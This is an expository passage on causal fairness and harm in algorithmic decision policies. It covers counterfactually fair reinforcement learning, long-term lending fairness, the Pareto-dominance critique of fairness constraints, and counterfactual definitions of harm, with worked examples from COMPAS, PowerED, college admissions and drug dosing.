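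Their second test used COMPAS records for 5,278 African-American and white defendants. The data contain no detention decisions, so Nabi and colleagues treated a score of at least 7 out of 10 as a decision to detain, which gives a detention rate of 28.9%. They also had to invent a reward. Detaining someone scores −1, releasing someone who does not reoffend scores 1, and releasing someone who does scores $-\theta$. If a defendant's probability of reoffending is $r$, release has an expected reward of $(1-r)-\theta r$, so detention is better when

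$$r>\frac{2}{1+\theta}.$$

The best unrestricted policy detains defendants whose risk is above two thirds when $\theta=2$ and above one half when $\theta=3$.

For most values of $\theta$, the fair policy had a smaller racial gap in detention than the unrestricted one, but the gap did not disappear. Both policies detained fewer people than the scores implied when $\theta$ was between 2 and 3, and more when it was above 3. Their rewards were nearly the same around $\theta=2.6$, even though they could detain different numbers of people, but differed greatly around 3. The reward lost by requiring fairness and the number of people detained therefore both depend on $\theta$, which the researchers chose.

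The study also shows how much information the method can discard. Prior convictions were a permitted reason for detention, but the fair policy could not use a defendant's actual convictions. It could use only age and sex, each recorded in two categories, so it could distinguish at most four kinds of defendant. Few courts would accept such a rule, even if the people proposing it agreed on which causal paths to permit.

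### When today's decision changes tomorrow's record

The hotline may receive several calls about one family, and an earlier visit can change what a later caller reports. *Reinforcement learning* is policy learning for long series of linked decisions like these. At each time $t$, the policy uses the person's current covariates $X_t$, known as the *state*, to make a decision $A_t$. A reward $R_t$ follows, and the person moves to a new state. The value of a policy is usually the expected sum $E[\sum_t\gamma^tR_t]$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count less.

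Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, extended counterfactual fairness to this setting. A policy meets their definition if, at every time $t$ and for every decision $a$,

$$P\big(A_t^{S\leftarrow s'}(\bar U_t)=a\big)=P\big(A_t^{S\leftarrow s}(\bar U_t)=a\big)$$

where $s$ is the person's actual attribute, $s'$ is any other value, and $\bar U_t$ contains the background factors inferred from the person's history so far. Both sides also keep the earlier decisions as they actually were. The definition makes no exception for permitted paths.

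Because the definition keeps earlier decisions fixed, a new policy can be counterfactually fair without making up for earlier discrimination. Suppose a clinic's old system denied a woman a counsellor for six weeks because of her sex, her condition got worse, and a new policy took over in the seventh week. The definition compares her with the man she would have been if he too had gone six weeks without a counsellor.

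The work grew out of PowerED, a study of patients taking opioid painkillers. Each week for 12 weeks, an algorithm chose whether each patient got a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a counsellor. The goal was to reduce opioid misuse without taking up too much of the counsellors' time. Hispanic patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so an algorithm that relies on reported pain might underestimate their need for a counsellor.

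Suppose being in group 1 rather than group 0 directly lowers a patient's reported pain score by 2 points each week. A patient in group 1 reports a score of 4 in the first week, so she would have reported 6 in group 0. Her second score equals half the first, plus a new background factor, minus 2 points because of her group. We can leave out her first call because it affects the score equally in either group. If she reports 5 in the second week, the background factor is $5-2+2=5$, and her score in group 0 would have been $3+5=8$. The difference has grown from 2 points to 3 because half of the first week's underreporting carries over. A clinic that added 2 points every week would therefore correct too little in the second week.

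Wang and colleagues deal with this by recomputing each person's whole history in order. For this patient, the second week's state becomes the pair $(8,5)$, her score in group 0 and her score in group 1. A patient in group 0 with the same background factors and the same earlier calls would have the same pair. The pair does not indicate which score is real, so a policy based only on the pair treats both patients alike. Unlike the averaging in the hotline method, this correction lets the policy respond to the patient's own pain.

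Wang and colleagues also replace each reward with an average of the rewards the person would have received in each group, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. This step is not needed for fairness, but it helps the algorithm find a policy with a higher value. They prove that if the counterfactual states and rewards are correct, every policy learned from the processed data is counterfactually fair. The institution can then use a standard learning algorithm without adding a fairness constraint.

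Getting the counterfactuals right is the hard part. The method assumes that nothing unrecorded distorts the comparison between groups, that the next state depends only on the person's group, current state and latest decision, and that these relations stay the same over time. It also assumes *additive noise*, meaning that each background factor adds the same amount to the state whatever the person's group. This applies the "add 9" model of Nancy's test score at every step, and we cannot establish from data that the assumption holds for individuals.

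### From a software example to real patients

In *PyCFRL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released software for the method and demonstrated it on artificial records of 500 people over 10 steps. They measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would have changed if the person had belonged to the other group.

| Policy | Value | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −1.444 | 0 |
| Uses the protected attribute | 8.606 | 0.407 |
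| Leaves out the attribute | 8.588 | 0.446 |
| Uses the processed data | 7.358 | 0.042 |

Processing the data removed about nine tenths of the unfairness but lost about an eighth of the improvement over random choice. Leaving out the attribute made the policy slightly less fair, because the state still contained information about it. The 4% that remained under the new method came from errors in estimating how states change.

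Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, replace additive noise with the weaker assumption that a person would have the same rank in either group. Suppose that, among patients with the same history, pain scores are spread evenly from 3 to 7 in group 1 and from 2 to 10 in group 0. A patient in group 1 who reports 6 is at the 75th percentile, so her score in group 0 would be 8, the 75th percentile there. Under additive noise, she would be 1 point above the average in both groups, which gives 7. Rank matching allows the attribute to change the spread of scores as well as their average, and it gives the same answer as the older method when noise is additive.

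It still requires each variable to have a single background factor, and a higher value of that factor must raise the variable in every group. The assumption is plausible if the factor is a patient's true pain and the variable is the pain she reports. It fails if the factor raises the scores of one group and lowers those of the other, as in the model that reversed every applicant's rank. Zhang and colleagues suggest that analysts could sometimes test the assumption, but only if they can say what the factor is and estimate it, which may require further assumptions.

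They prove upper bounds on the remaining unfairness and the lost value, which generally tighten with more data if the counterfactual estimates improve. In simulations with non-additive noise, their method was fairer than every alternative except random choice, but had a lower value than the policies that ignored counterfactual fairness. The older method was less fair and had a lower value than the new one, and its results varied widely between runs.

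Zhang and colleagues then analysed the records of 207 PowerED patients. They treated education, ethnicity, sex and age in turn as the protected attribute, and repeated each analysis 50 times. The average unfairness was:

| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Leaves out the attribute | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Additive noise | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
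| Rank matching | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Leaving out the attribute produced most of the improvement. Rank matching reduced unfairness further for education and ethnicity, but did slightly worse than omission for sex. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex had little connection with the pain scores, so the correction added more error than it removed. Before adopting a more elaborate correction, a clinic should therefore compare it with omission.

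This comparison probably favours rank matching. The patients' counterfactual scores are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues estimated them by rank matching and used those estimates to judge every method. If ranks are not the same across groups, both the correction and the test of it are wrong.

The results for value are even less informative. Fairness seems to have reduced value very little, but no policy did even 1% better than choosing calls at random, so there was little gain to reduce. A dataset in which learning clearly helps patients would be a better test of how much fairness reduces value.

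### Where a long-term gap comes from

Counterfactual fairness at every step does not guarantee that groups end up equally well off. Even if a bank ignores race in every decision, one group's credit scores might keep falling behind because of events outside the bank. Lear and Zhang measure such long-term unfairness by the gap between groups in *qualification gain*, the total improvement in people's qualifications while a policy is in use.

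They divide each group's gain into three parts by comparing the actual policy $\pi$ with two imaginary ones. The first, $\pi_0$, never lends to anyone. The second is a hybrid, in which people move between states as they would under $\pi$, but the analyst counts each step's gain as if the bank had refused the loan at that step. Writing $G$ for the expected total gain,

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{G(\pi)-G(\text{hybrid})}_{\text{direct impact}}+\underbrace{G(\text{hybrid})-G(\pi_0)}_{\text{delayed impact}}+\underbrace{G(\pi_0)}_{\text{spurious effect}}$$

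The direct impact is what loans add at the time the bank makes them. The delayed impact comes from earlier loans, which put people in states where they gain more or less on their own. The spurious effect is what people would have gained without the bank. Unlike the spurious effect in the path-specific decomposition, this is a gain the policy did not cause. Discrimination elsewhere may well cause a gap in it.

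Suppose a bank lends once, in the first of two years, to everyone in group 0 and to half of group 1. A loan immediately adds 10 points to a borrower's credit score, and borrowers gain another 4 points on their own in the second year. Without a loan, members of group 0 gain 1 point a year and members of group 1 gain nothing. (In the first year, borrowers in group 0 gain that point as well as the 10 from the loan.)

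| Part of the gain | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct impact | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Delayed impact | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Spurious effect | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 8 |

If the bank lent to everyone in both groups, the direct gap would disappear, and the delayed impact would be 4 points in group 1 and 3 in group 0. The spurious gap would remain at 2 points, and the total gap would be 1 point. Separating the total gap into its parts therefore helps the bank see which disparities it could remove by changing its lending and which it could only offset.

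The direct impact also depends on benefit fairness. Lear and Zhang show that it equals the sum, over the states people pass through, of the benefit of a loan in each state times the chance of getting one there. If both groups pass through states with the same distribution of benefits, lending equally to people who benefit equally closes the direct gap. But if one group spends more time in states where loans help little, benefit fairness can leave a gap.

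Lear and Zhang tested these ideas in a simulated loan market. Repaying a loan raised the borrower's credit level by one step and defaulting lowered it by one, while other events could move it either way. In two versions of the market, one group started with lower credit. In the third, both groups started with equal credit, but outside events lowered one group's credit more often. Lear and Zhang trained one policy with a penalty on the long-term gap and another with an added penalty for benefit unfairness.

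Both policies had smaller gaps in qualification gain than a policy optimized only for profit and two optimized for other kinds of fairness. The policy with only the first penalty remained fairly competitive on profit, but adding the second penalty tended to reduce profit. Training changed the direct gap more than the delayed one, and a stronger penalty for benefit unfairness shrank the direct gap further.

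Policies trained to reduce a gap unsurprisingly reduced it more, and the market was artificial, although real loan data supplied its repayment rates. The size of the gap also depends on how one measures a gain. Lear and Zhang used the difference between the cubes of the new and old credit levels, reasoning that progress is harder near the top. A step from level 5 to level 6 therefore counts nearly five times as much as a step from 2 to 3. A policy could satisfy their measure even if people who started near the bottom climbed far more steps than people near the top, or fail it even if everyone climbed the same number.

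A lender can also keep its decision rule and help people meet it. Gumucio and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness*, propose a system that recommends improvements, such as a training course, to each person over several rounds within a fixed total budget. In their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, the system balanced fairness in each round against long-term fairness better than the methods they compared it with. They also found that repeatedly giving advice designed for a single decision could worsen long-term unfairness.

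## Whether causally fair policies leave everyone worse off

In most of the experiments, fair policies earned less reward than unrestricted ones. Someone who cares about fairness can accept that loss in order to treat people properly. Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They prove that, for almost every population, a policy that exactly satisfies any of several causal definitions of fairness is strongly Pareto dominated, which means that there is another feasible policy that every stakeholder in a broad class would prefer. The class includes stakeholders who mainly want to help the disadvantaged group.

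### A cut-off for each group

Their example is a college with places for only a fraction $b$ of its applicants. All stakeholders want admitted students to graduate, and some also want more students from group 1, which is underrepresented. A stakeholder's utility from admitting an applicant in group $s$ with covariates $x$ is

$$u(s,x)=r(s,x)+\lambda\cdot 1[s=1],\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

where $r(s,x)$ is the chance that the applicant would graduate if admitted. Stakeholders differ only in $\lambda$, the value they place on diversity. If $\lambda=0.25$, one more student from group 1 is worth a quarter of a graduate.

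Suppose the college admits a member of group 1 who has a 50% chance of graduating and rejects another member of group 1 who has a 70% chance. Swapping them would add 0.2 expected graduates and leave diversity unchanged, so every stakeholder would approve. An efficient policy leaves no such swaps, so it admits the applicants with the best chances within each group, down to some cut-off. The cut-offs can differ between groups because stakeholders disagree about swaps between groups. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that efficient policies take this form for any stakeholders who agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within a group.

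In a hypothetical example, 1,000 applicants from each group compete for the same 1,000 places. Their chances of graduating are spread evenly from 0 to 100% in group 0 and from 0 to 80% in group 1.

| Policy | Admitted from group 0 | Admitted from group 1 | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for both groups (44%) | 556 | 444 | 678 |
| Top half of each group | 500 | 500 | 675 |
| Most graduates under counterfactual equalized odds | 521 | 479 | 656 |
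| Lottery | 500 | 500 | 450 |

The single cut-off is best for a stakeholder with $\lambda=0$, and taking the top half of each group is best for one with $\lambda=0.1$. Both policies are efficient. The other two policies are inefficient because taking the top half of each group produces more graduates than either of them and at least as much diversity.

### Two cut-offs and too many conditions

Counterfactual equalized odds requires both groups to have the same admission rate among applicants who would graduate, and the same rate among those who would not. The college can adjust only two cut-offs, one for each group, and filling its places while meeting the first condition determines both. In the example, it must take the top half of each group, which admits 75% of the applicants who would graduate in both groups. But it then admits 25% of those who would not graduate in group 0 and 33% in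 group 1, so the second condition fails.

To comply, the college has to turn away some strong applicants in group 0 and admit weaker ones until its error rates there match those in group 1, where graduation is harder to predict. This leaves it with 656 graduates. Taking the top half of each group would give it 19 more graduates and 21 more students from group 1.

The general proof follows the same reasoning:

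1. Any policy that is not strongly dominated uses a cut-off for each group. The limit on places and one fairness condition leave at most one such policy.
2. Take a population in which this policy happens to satisfy the remaining condition too. Moving a few people from one side of a cut-off to the other, without affecting the first condition, breaks the second.
3. Because almost any small disturbance of this kind breaks the coincidence, the populations in which it holds are negligible.

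If there are finitely many combinations of covariates and outcomes, each population is a point in a space of probabilities, and "almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in that space. Ordinary volume is not available for infinitely many combinations, so Nilforoshan and colleagues use a generalisation called *prevalence*. They also assume that utilities are spread continuously, without large clumps of applicants with exactly the same utility.

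The theorem does not show that the loss is large, and the loss could be tiny in a population close to an exception. Not all the exceptions are unlikely coincidences. If both groups had the same distribution of chances, one cut-off would satisfy both conditions, and a society could make the distributions the same by removing the causes of the difference.

The result also covers principal fairness, counterfactual fairness and many path-specific definitions. Counterfactual predictive parity is easier to satisfy because it adds only one condition, and the single cut-off in the example satisfies it. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that it too leads to dominated policies when chances of graduating follow certain beta distributions (bell-shaped or skewed curves) and group 1 has the lower average.

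### A simulated admissions round

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrated the theorem by simulating a college that could admit half of its 100,000 applicants, a third of whom were in group 1. Members of group 1 had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowered their academic preparation and test scores. The college saw only each applicant's group and score. For each definition of fairness, the team used linear programming to find the best policy for a stakeholder with $\lambda=0.25$.

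Every one of these policies was strongly dominated, meaning that another policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from group 1. The worst cases were counterfactual fairness and a path-specific version that blocked only the path from race through educational opportunities to the test score. Under either definition, the college's best allowed policy was to admit every applicant with probability one half.

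### When fairness requires a lottery

A second theorem explains this result. Counterfactual fairness requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people she might have been in the other group. Suppose that each applicant, given her actual score, could have had any score in the other group. The argument then runs:

1. Find the record with the highest chance of admission, $p$, and suppose it belongs to group 0.
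2. By the definition, $p$ equals a weighted average of the chances that members of group 1 have at each possible score.
3. None of those chances is above $p$, so their average can be $p$ only if all of them equal $p$. Everyone in group 1 therefore has chance $p$.
4. Any other applicant in group 0 must have a chance equal to an average over group 1, where every chance is $p$. So her chance is $p$ as well.

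If the college also knew something that race does not influence, such as age in this model, it could use that, but it would have to admit people by age alone, whatever their scores. The fair detention policy for COMPAS, which could use only age and sex, was similarly crude.

No lottery is needed if race shifts every score by the same amount. If the shift is 9 points, as in Nancy's case, each applicant has exactly one counterfactual score, and setting the cut-offs for the two groups 9 points apart gives each applicant the same decision in either group. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unusual, which is plausible for test scores.

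Their simulation nevertheless shows how sensitive the result is. They generated scores from

$$T=50+4O+4Q+OQ+7\varepsilon,$$

where $O$ is opportunity, $Q$ is preparation and $\varepsilon$ is chance. Moving an applicant from group 0 to group 1 lowers both $O$ and $Q$ by 1, which lowers her score by $7+O+Q$, an amount that varies between applicants. Without the product term $OQ$, everyone would lose exactly 8 points, and the college could use two cut-offs instead of a lottery. A slight variation in the effect of race can therefore force exact fairness from a sensible rule to a lottery, even if the sensible rule would treat almost everyone the same in either group.

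### Exact fairness and averages

That sensitivity is a reason to doubt that fairness should be exact. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend this work to non-causal definitions in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, and write that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate constraints. This is right if the tolerance is so small that no efficient policy meets it, but a modest tolerance can avoid most of the loss. If the college in the example admits the top 520 from group 0 and the top 480 from group 1, the gap between groups is about 4 percentage points on each condition, and 677 students graduate. Closing the gap completely would mean about 21 fewer graduates.

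The lottery result also depends on requiring fairness separately for each combination of applicants' covariates. Nabi and Benkeser instead constrain the average effect along forbidden paths over the whole population, and their method allows this average to be bounded rather than exactly zero. Two cut-offs can often satisfy one average condition and a limit on places, so an efficient policy may comply. This protection is weaker because opposite effects within a group can cancel, as in the interview example.

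### Who the stakeholders are

The theorem assumes that stakeholders rank the members of each group in the same order. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of graduating from this college and a 75% chance elsewhere, while another from the same group has chances of 50% and 10%. Someone who counts the college's graduates prefers the first applicant, while someone who counts additional degrees prefers the second, because admission raises that applicant's chance of graduating by 40 percentage points rather than 5. With both people on the committee, the theorem does not apply, and more policies are efficient because many swaps no longer have unanimous support.

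Agreement is more likely in other settings. Corbett-Davies and colleagues contrast admissions with screening for diabetes, where there are enough tests for everyone and each patient's interest can be considered separately. A rule that equalised screening rates could give tests to people who would be better off without them, or withhold tests from people who need them.

The stakeholders in the theorem are people who judge a policy by its totals, not the applicants, so "everyone" is misleading. A weak applicant has an even chance of admission under the lottery and none if the college takes the top half of each group, so the lottery does not leave her worse off.

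The law may also rule out the policy they prefer. In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, although they may consider an applicant's account of how race affected her life and may seek economic or geographic diversity. A college therefore could not set a separate cut-off for each race. This does little to support counterfactual equalized odds, since the policy that satisfies that criterion in the example also treats the groups differently.

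### Fairness as a limit on what may be done to a person

A more fundamental reply is that fairness limits how an institution may treat someone, regardless of the overall outcome. The theorem does not cover stakeholders who hold this view, because they care about more than graduates and diversity. They can accept the proof and still say that a college must not reject an applicant because of his race, just as a court must not punish an innocent man to deter crime.

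The theorem cannot refute this view, but it shows what we give up by adopting it, and that sacrifice is easier to justify for some definitions of fairness than for others. A ban on rejecting people for their race protects people who would have an obvious complaint. Counterfactual equalized odds compares rates between groups, and in the example the college satisfies it by turning away strong applicants from group 0. Fewer members of group 1 get in than if the college took the top half of each group, so it is hard to see whose complaint this answers. A lottery treats applicants alike regardless of race, but a strong applicant from group 1 could reasonably object that it also ignores all her achievements.

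### What each path costs

Later causal work has mostly confirmed that fairness reduces accuracy, and has tried to measure the loss for each causal path. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure how much removing the protected attribute's effect along each path increases a predictor's error and how much it narrows the gap between groups. Dividing the reduction in the gap by the increase in error shows which path narrows the gap most for a given loss of accuracy. On several real datasets, they found that fairness and accuracy were almost always in tension.

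Their linear example shows why the added error varies. The extra error from removing a direct effect grows with the square of that effect, while the gap shrinks only in proportion to it, so removing a small direct effect adds little error relative to how much it narrows the gap. Removing the indirect effect as well means ignoring the mediator, including its information about differences within each group. Counterfactual fairness does not require both effects to be zero. The rule that subtracted 9 points from women's scores kept the score and offset the influence of sex on it, so its nonzero direct and indirect effects cancelled out.

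Plečko and Bareinboim also explain why some researchers find almost no trade-off. Those researchers often study equal error rates, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. Better information about applicants can therefore reduce the loss from requiring equal error rates, but it does not do the same for a requirement to ignore a causal path that predicts the outcome.

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more optimistically that causal models soften these conflicts by blocking only illegitimate paths. In their simulation of hospital readmissions, age could legitimately affect the prediction through laboratory results, but not directly or through insurance type. A general penalty on differences by age weakened both kinds of influence and substantially reduced accuracy, whereas a model that used the causal graph kept the laboratory results. This is a good argument for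 targeted constraints over general ones, but it rests on one artificial dataset, and Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem still applies because it covers targeted constraints too. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some conflicts are disagreements about values that no causal model can remove.

### Stating preferences over outcomes

If the trouble comes from constraints, one alternative is to specify the results one wants and look for the policy that best achieves them. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. Missing a court date can lead to arrest and jail. Offering rides where they raise attendance most per dollar favours people who live near the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away. With a budget of about \$80,000,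 this policy would spend \$7.40 per white client and \$5.38 per Vietnamese client. These figures assume that rides cost \$5 a mile and that everyone who gets one attends.

They therefore subtract a penalty for unequal spending from the reward:

$$U(\pi)=E[\text{reward}]-\sum_g\lambda_g\,\big|\text{spending per person in group }g-\text{average spending per person}\big|$$

Because the penalty uses absolute differences, linear programming can find the best policy in a second or two for 1,000 types of client. The penalty depends only on who gets a ride and what the ride costs, so an agency can calculate it without estimating what a Vietnamese client's life would have been like had he been white. The agency must still estimate how much rides help.

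The agency also has to choose $\lambda_g$. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans to divide rides between equal numbers of Black and white residents when Black residents lived farther from the court. Most would accept more missed appearances in return for more rides for Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about half the rides on average, but answers varied widely within each party. The poll is a good argument against imposing one formal rule everywhere, but it is just as much a problem for a method that needs a single number from people who disagree. The agency may also be forbidden to use race in allocating rides.

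### Choosing the fairest efficient policy

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, avoid setting such a number in advance. They first keep only the policies under which neither group could gain more without the other gaining less, then pick the least unfair of these by whatever measure the decision maker prefers. This method never makes both groups worse off for the sake of fairness, whereas Bian and colleagues' double fairness puts fairness before reward.

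In the job-training example, training raised employment by 40 percentage points in group 0 and 20 in group 1. Suppose the groups are equally large and there are places for half of all applicants. If unfairness is the gap between the groups' gains, training nobody is perfectly fair, but Viviano and Bradic's method excludes it because it leaves every place unfilled. The fairest efficient policy trains a third of group 0 and two thirds of group 1, which raises employment by about 13 points in each. Giving every place to group 0 would raise average employment by 20 points, so a policy can be efficient in this sense and still give up a third of the possible benefit.

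Viviano and Bradic tested the method on the 335 applicants for entrepreneurship training described earlier, with at most 150 places available. The table gives the estimated share of each sex who would later work in a start-up.

| Policy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average, may use sex | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Highest average, may not use sex | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| As above, and women must gain at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
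| Fairest efficient policy (most equal admission rates) | 43.3% | 20.8% |

The third policy obeys two fairness constraints, yet both women and men do worse under it than under the first. This is a real-data example of the objection, but a slight one. The difference for men is equivalent to about two people, and the table has no margins of error. The fairest efficient policy helps women most, but it lowers the overall share working in start-ups from about 30% to 27%. Choosing it is equivalent to giving women's welfare 92% of the weight, although women were only 26% of the applicants. Viviano and Bradic regard it as an advantage that nobody has to defend such a weight before the policy is chosen, but the men who lose places may still ask for a defence of it.

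Their method also measures each group's welfare by its average gain, which can conceal harm to individuals just as average reward does.

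## What it means for a decision to harm someone

To count the individuals whom a policy harms, we need a definition of harm. The leading one in philosophy, the *counterfactual comparative account*, holds that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. If a person with covariates $x$ received decision $a$ and had outcome $y$, the *counterfactual harm* is

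$$h(a,x,y)=E\big[\max\{0,\;u(Y(\bar a))-u(y)\}\;\big|\;X=x,\,A=a,\,Y=y\big].$$

Here $u$ measures how good an outcome is for the person, and $\bar a$ is a baseline decision, such as giving no treatment. The formula counts only cases in which the baseline would have been better for her. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

Richens and colleagues compare two drugs for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others. The second cures 80% but kills 20% through an allergic reaction. If these responses are unrelated to whether a patient would have survived untreated, every 100 patients divide into four principal strata as follows:

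| | Helped | Harmed | Well either way | Badly off either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | 30 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Second drug | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

With either drug, 80 patients survive, 30 more than without treatment, but the second drug kills 10 patients who would have lived without it. The formula also applies once the outcome is known. If a patient dies after taking the second drug, there is a 10 in 20 chance that she would have survived without it, so the harm is 0.5. For a patient who dies after taking the first drug, the harm is zero.

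A decision maker who wants to avoid harm can subtract $\lambda h$ from the utility, where $\lambda$ is called *harm aversion*. With $\lambda=1$, an extra unit of harm is acceptable only if it comes with at least two extra units of benefit.

### Why outcomes alone are not enough

Suppose a hospital tries to avoid harm without using counterfactuals, by scoring a death after the second drug as worse than a death after the first. It will choose the first drug, which is harmless. At another hospital, the first drug causes the allergic reactions and the second is harmless. Survival is still 80% with each drug, so if this hospital uses the same scoring rule, it will also choose the first drug. In every 100 patients, that drug now kills 10 who would otherwise have lived.

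Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for any objective that depends only on a person's covariates, the decision and the outcome. If the person's utility depends enough on the outcome, and there are at least two alternatives to the baseline, then outcomes could arise in a way that makes the objective favour a needlessly harmful decision. Retraining on new data does not help, because the two hospitals' data look the same.

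The theorem shows that harm is not a function of outcomes, but not that a machine could learn to avoid harm. The harm-averse decision maker in the proof knows the true causal model, but a real hospital with only outcome data could not tell which of the two situations it was in.

Avoiding harm also differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has made a risky investment, and her software assistant can scale it up or down, cancel it, or add a trade that earns her a guaranteed extra 10 dollars. An assistant that penalises variance never picks the extra trade, however large the penalty, and may cancel the investment instead. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant picks the trade because it leaves Alice better off whatever the market does.

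### The drug-dose study

Richens and colleagues applied their measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. Their model of how each daily dose reduces symptoms came from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, and their baseline was a dose of zero. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg. With a harm aversion of 100, the best dose was 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose from 19.3 mg could halve the expected harm while making the drug 0.2% less effective, or reduce the harm by 90% while making it 2% less effective.

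These percentages make the harm seem larger than it is. The model's published parameters imply that 19.3 mg improves symptoms by about 10.4 points on average, while the expected harm is about 0.005 points. Only about 4 patients in 1,000 would do worse on that dose than on none, which is why harm aversion has to be so high to change the dose much. The outcome measures only symptoms of the illness, so the study leaves out side effects, a common reason to prefer a lower dose. The variation in response comes from the meta-analysis's random effects, which normally describe differences between trials rather than between patients. The study illustrates the method well but is weak evidence about how many patients the drug harms.

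### "First, do no harm" as a weight

An ordinary utility gives the same score to every treated patient who dies, whether the treatment killed her or merely failed to save her. The utilities of Ben-Michael and colleagues, introduced earlier, can instead count a harm $w$ times as much as a benefit. If treating anyone costs $c$, the expected gain from treating people with covariates $x$ is

$$P(\text{helped}\mid x)-w\,P(\text{harmed}\mid x)-c.$$

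Since the share helped equals $\tau(x)$ plus the share harmed, the best policy treats people when

$$\tau(x)\ \ge\ c+(w-1)\,P(\text{harmed}\mid x).$$

With $w=1$, this is the ordinary rule from the first section. Ben-Michael and colleagues interpret "first, do no harm" as a weight above 1, which raises the threshold most where treatment harms the most people. For outcomes that are either good or bad, $w$ equals $1+\lambda$. If the two drugs cost nothing, the first is worth giving at any weight, but the second only if $w$ is at most 4.

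Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, doubt that the Hippocratic principle means this. Withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a patient it would save. Valuing the first more highly depends on the view that giving the drug is something the doctor does, while withholding it merely allows something to happen. They also point out that medical ethics requires doctors to take due care when outcomes are uncertain. A doctor who chooses between two treatments with equally good average results meets that standard, even if some of her patients would have done better on the other treatment.

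They therefore describe another definition, *interventionist harm*, which means giving a patient a treatment with a worse expected outcome than the alternative, given what is known about her. By this definition, neither drug in the example is harmful. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer the first drug, which would count against this definition, but they offer no evidence of that preference.

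### Baselines, omissions and other causes

The amount of harm depends on the baseline. Suppose guidelines recommend the first drug, a doctor gives a patient nothing, and she dies. The doctor did no harm compared with no treatment, but the harm is 0.6 compared with following the guidelines, because the drug would have had a 60% chance of saving her.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that on this approach the baseline decision can never do harm. If guidelines recommend the second drug and a patient dies of an allergic reaction to it, comparing the decision with the guidelines shows no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that this comparison shows only that the decision was no worse than itself, and that "no treatment" is the right baseline for asking whether the drug hurt the patient. The reply is fair, but it means a figure for a policy's harm is incomplete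 without a baseline and a reason for choosing it.

The baseline also separates harming people from failing to help them. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but she has hardly harmed him. The natural baseline is no gift, so the harm is zero. If Alice works in a shop where Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural baseline is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him. The causal facts are the same in both cases, so choosing the baseline requires a view about what Bob is owed.

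A harder problem arises when something else would have caused the harm anyway. Suppose Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. Without Alice's theft, Bob would have lost two dollars instead of one, so under the formula Alice did not harm him. Richens and colleagues deal with this by leaving out the theft's effect on Eve. If neither Alice nor Eve had stolen, Bob would have kept his dollar, so Alice harmed him.

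But suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. If we left out Eve's behaviour, the shot would now count as harmful, since Bob would have lived. Richens and colleagues therefore use the ordinary comparison here. The two stories have equivalent causal models, and a formula that uses only the model cannot treat them differently, so someone has to judge which consequences of Alice's action are relevant.

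*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the *harm rate*, the share of people whom a policy leaves worse off. A drug might affect patients both directly and through its toxicity. In one of the paper's examples, each path harms half the patients, but the other path always offsets that harm, so the drug leaves nobody worse off. Knowing the harm rate for each path could help someone improve the drug, but these patients have no reason to complain about receiving it.

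### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Beckers and colleagues define harm differently. On their account, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. Her outcome is worse than a default level of well-being.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The default replaces the baseline decision. For example, withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, who can expect one, but not a waiter in a country where tips are unusual. The second condition uses a definition of causation that allows some facts to be held as they actually were. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived if he had not had the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

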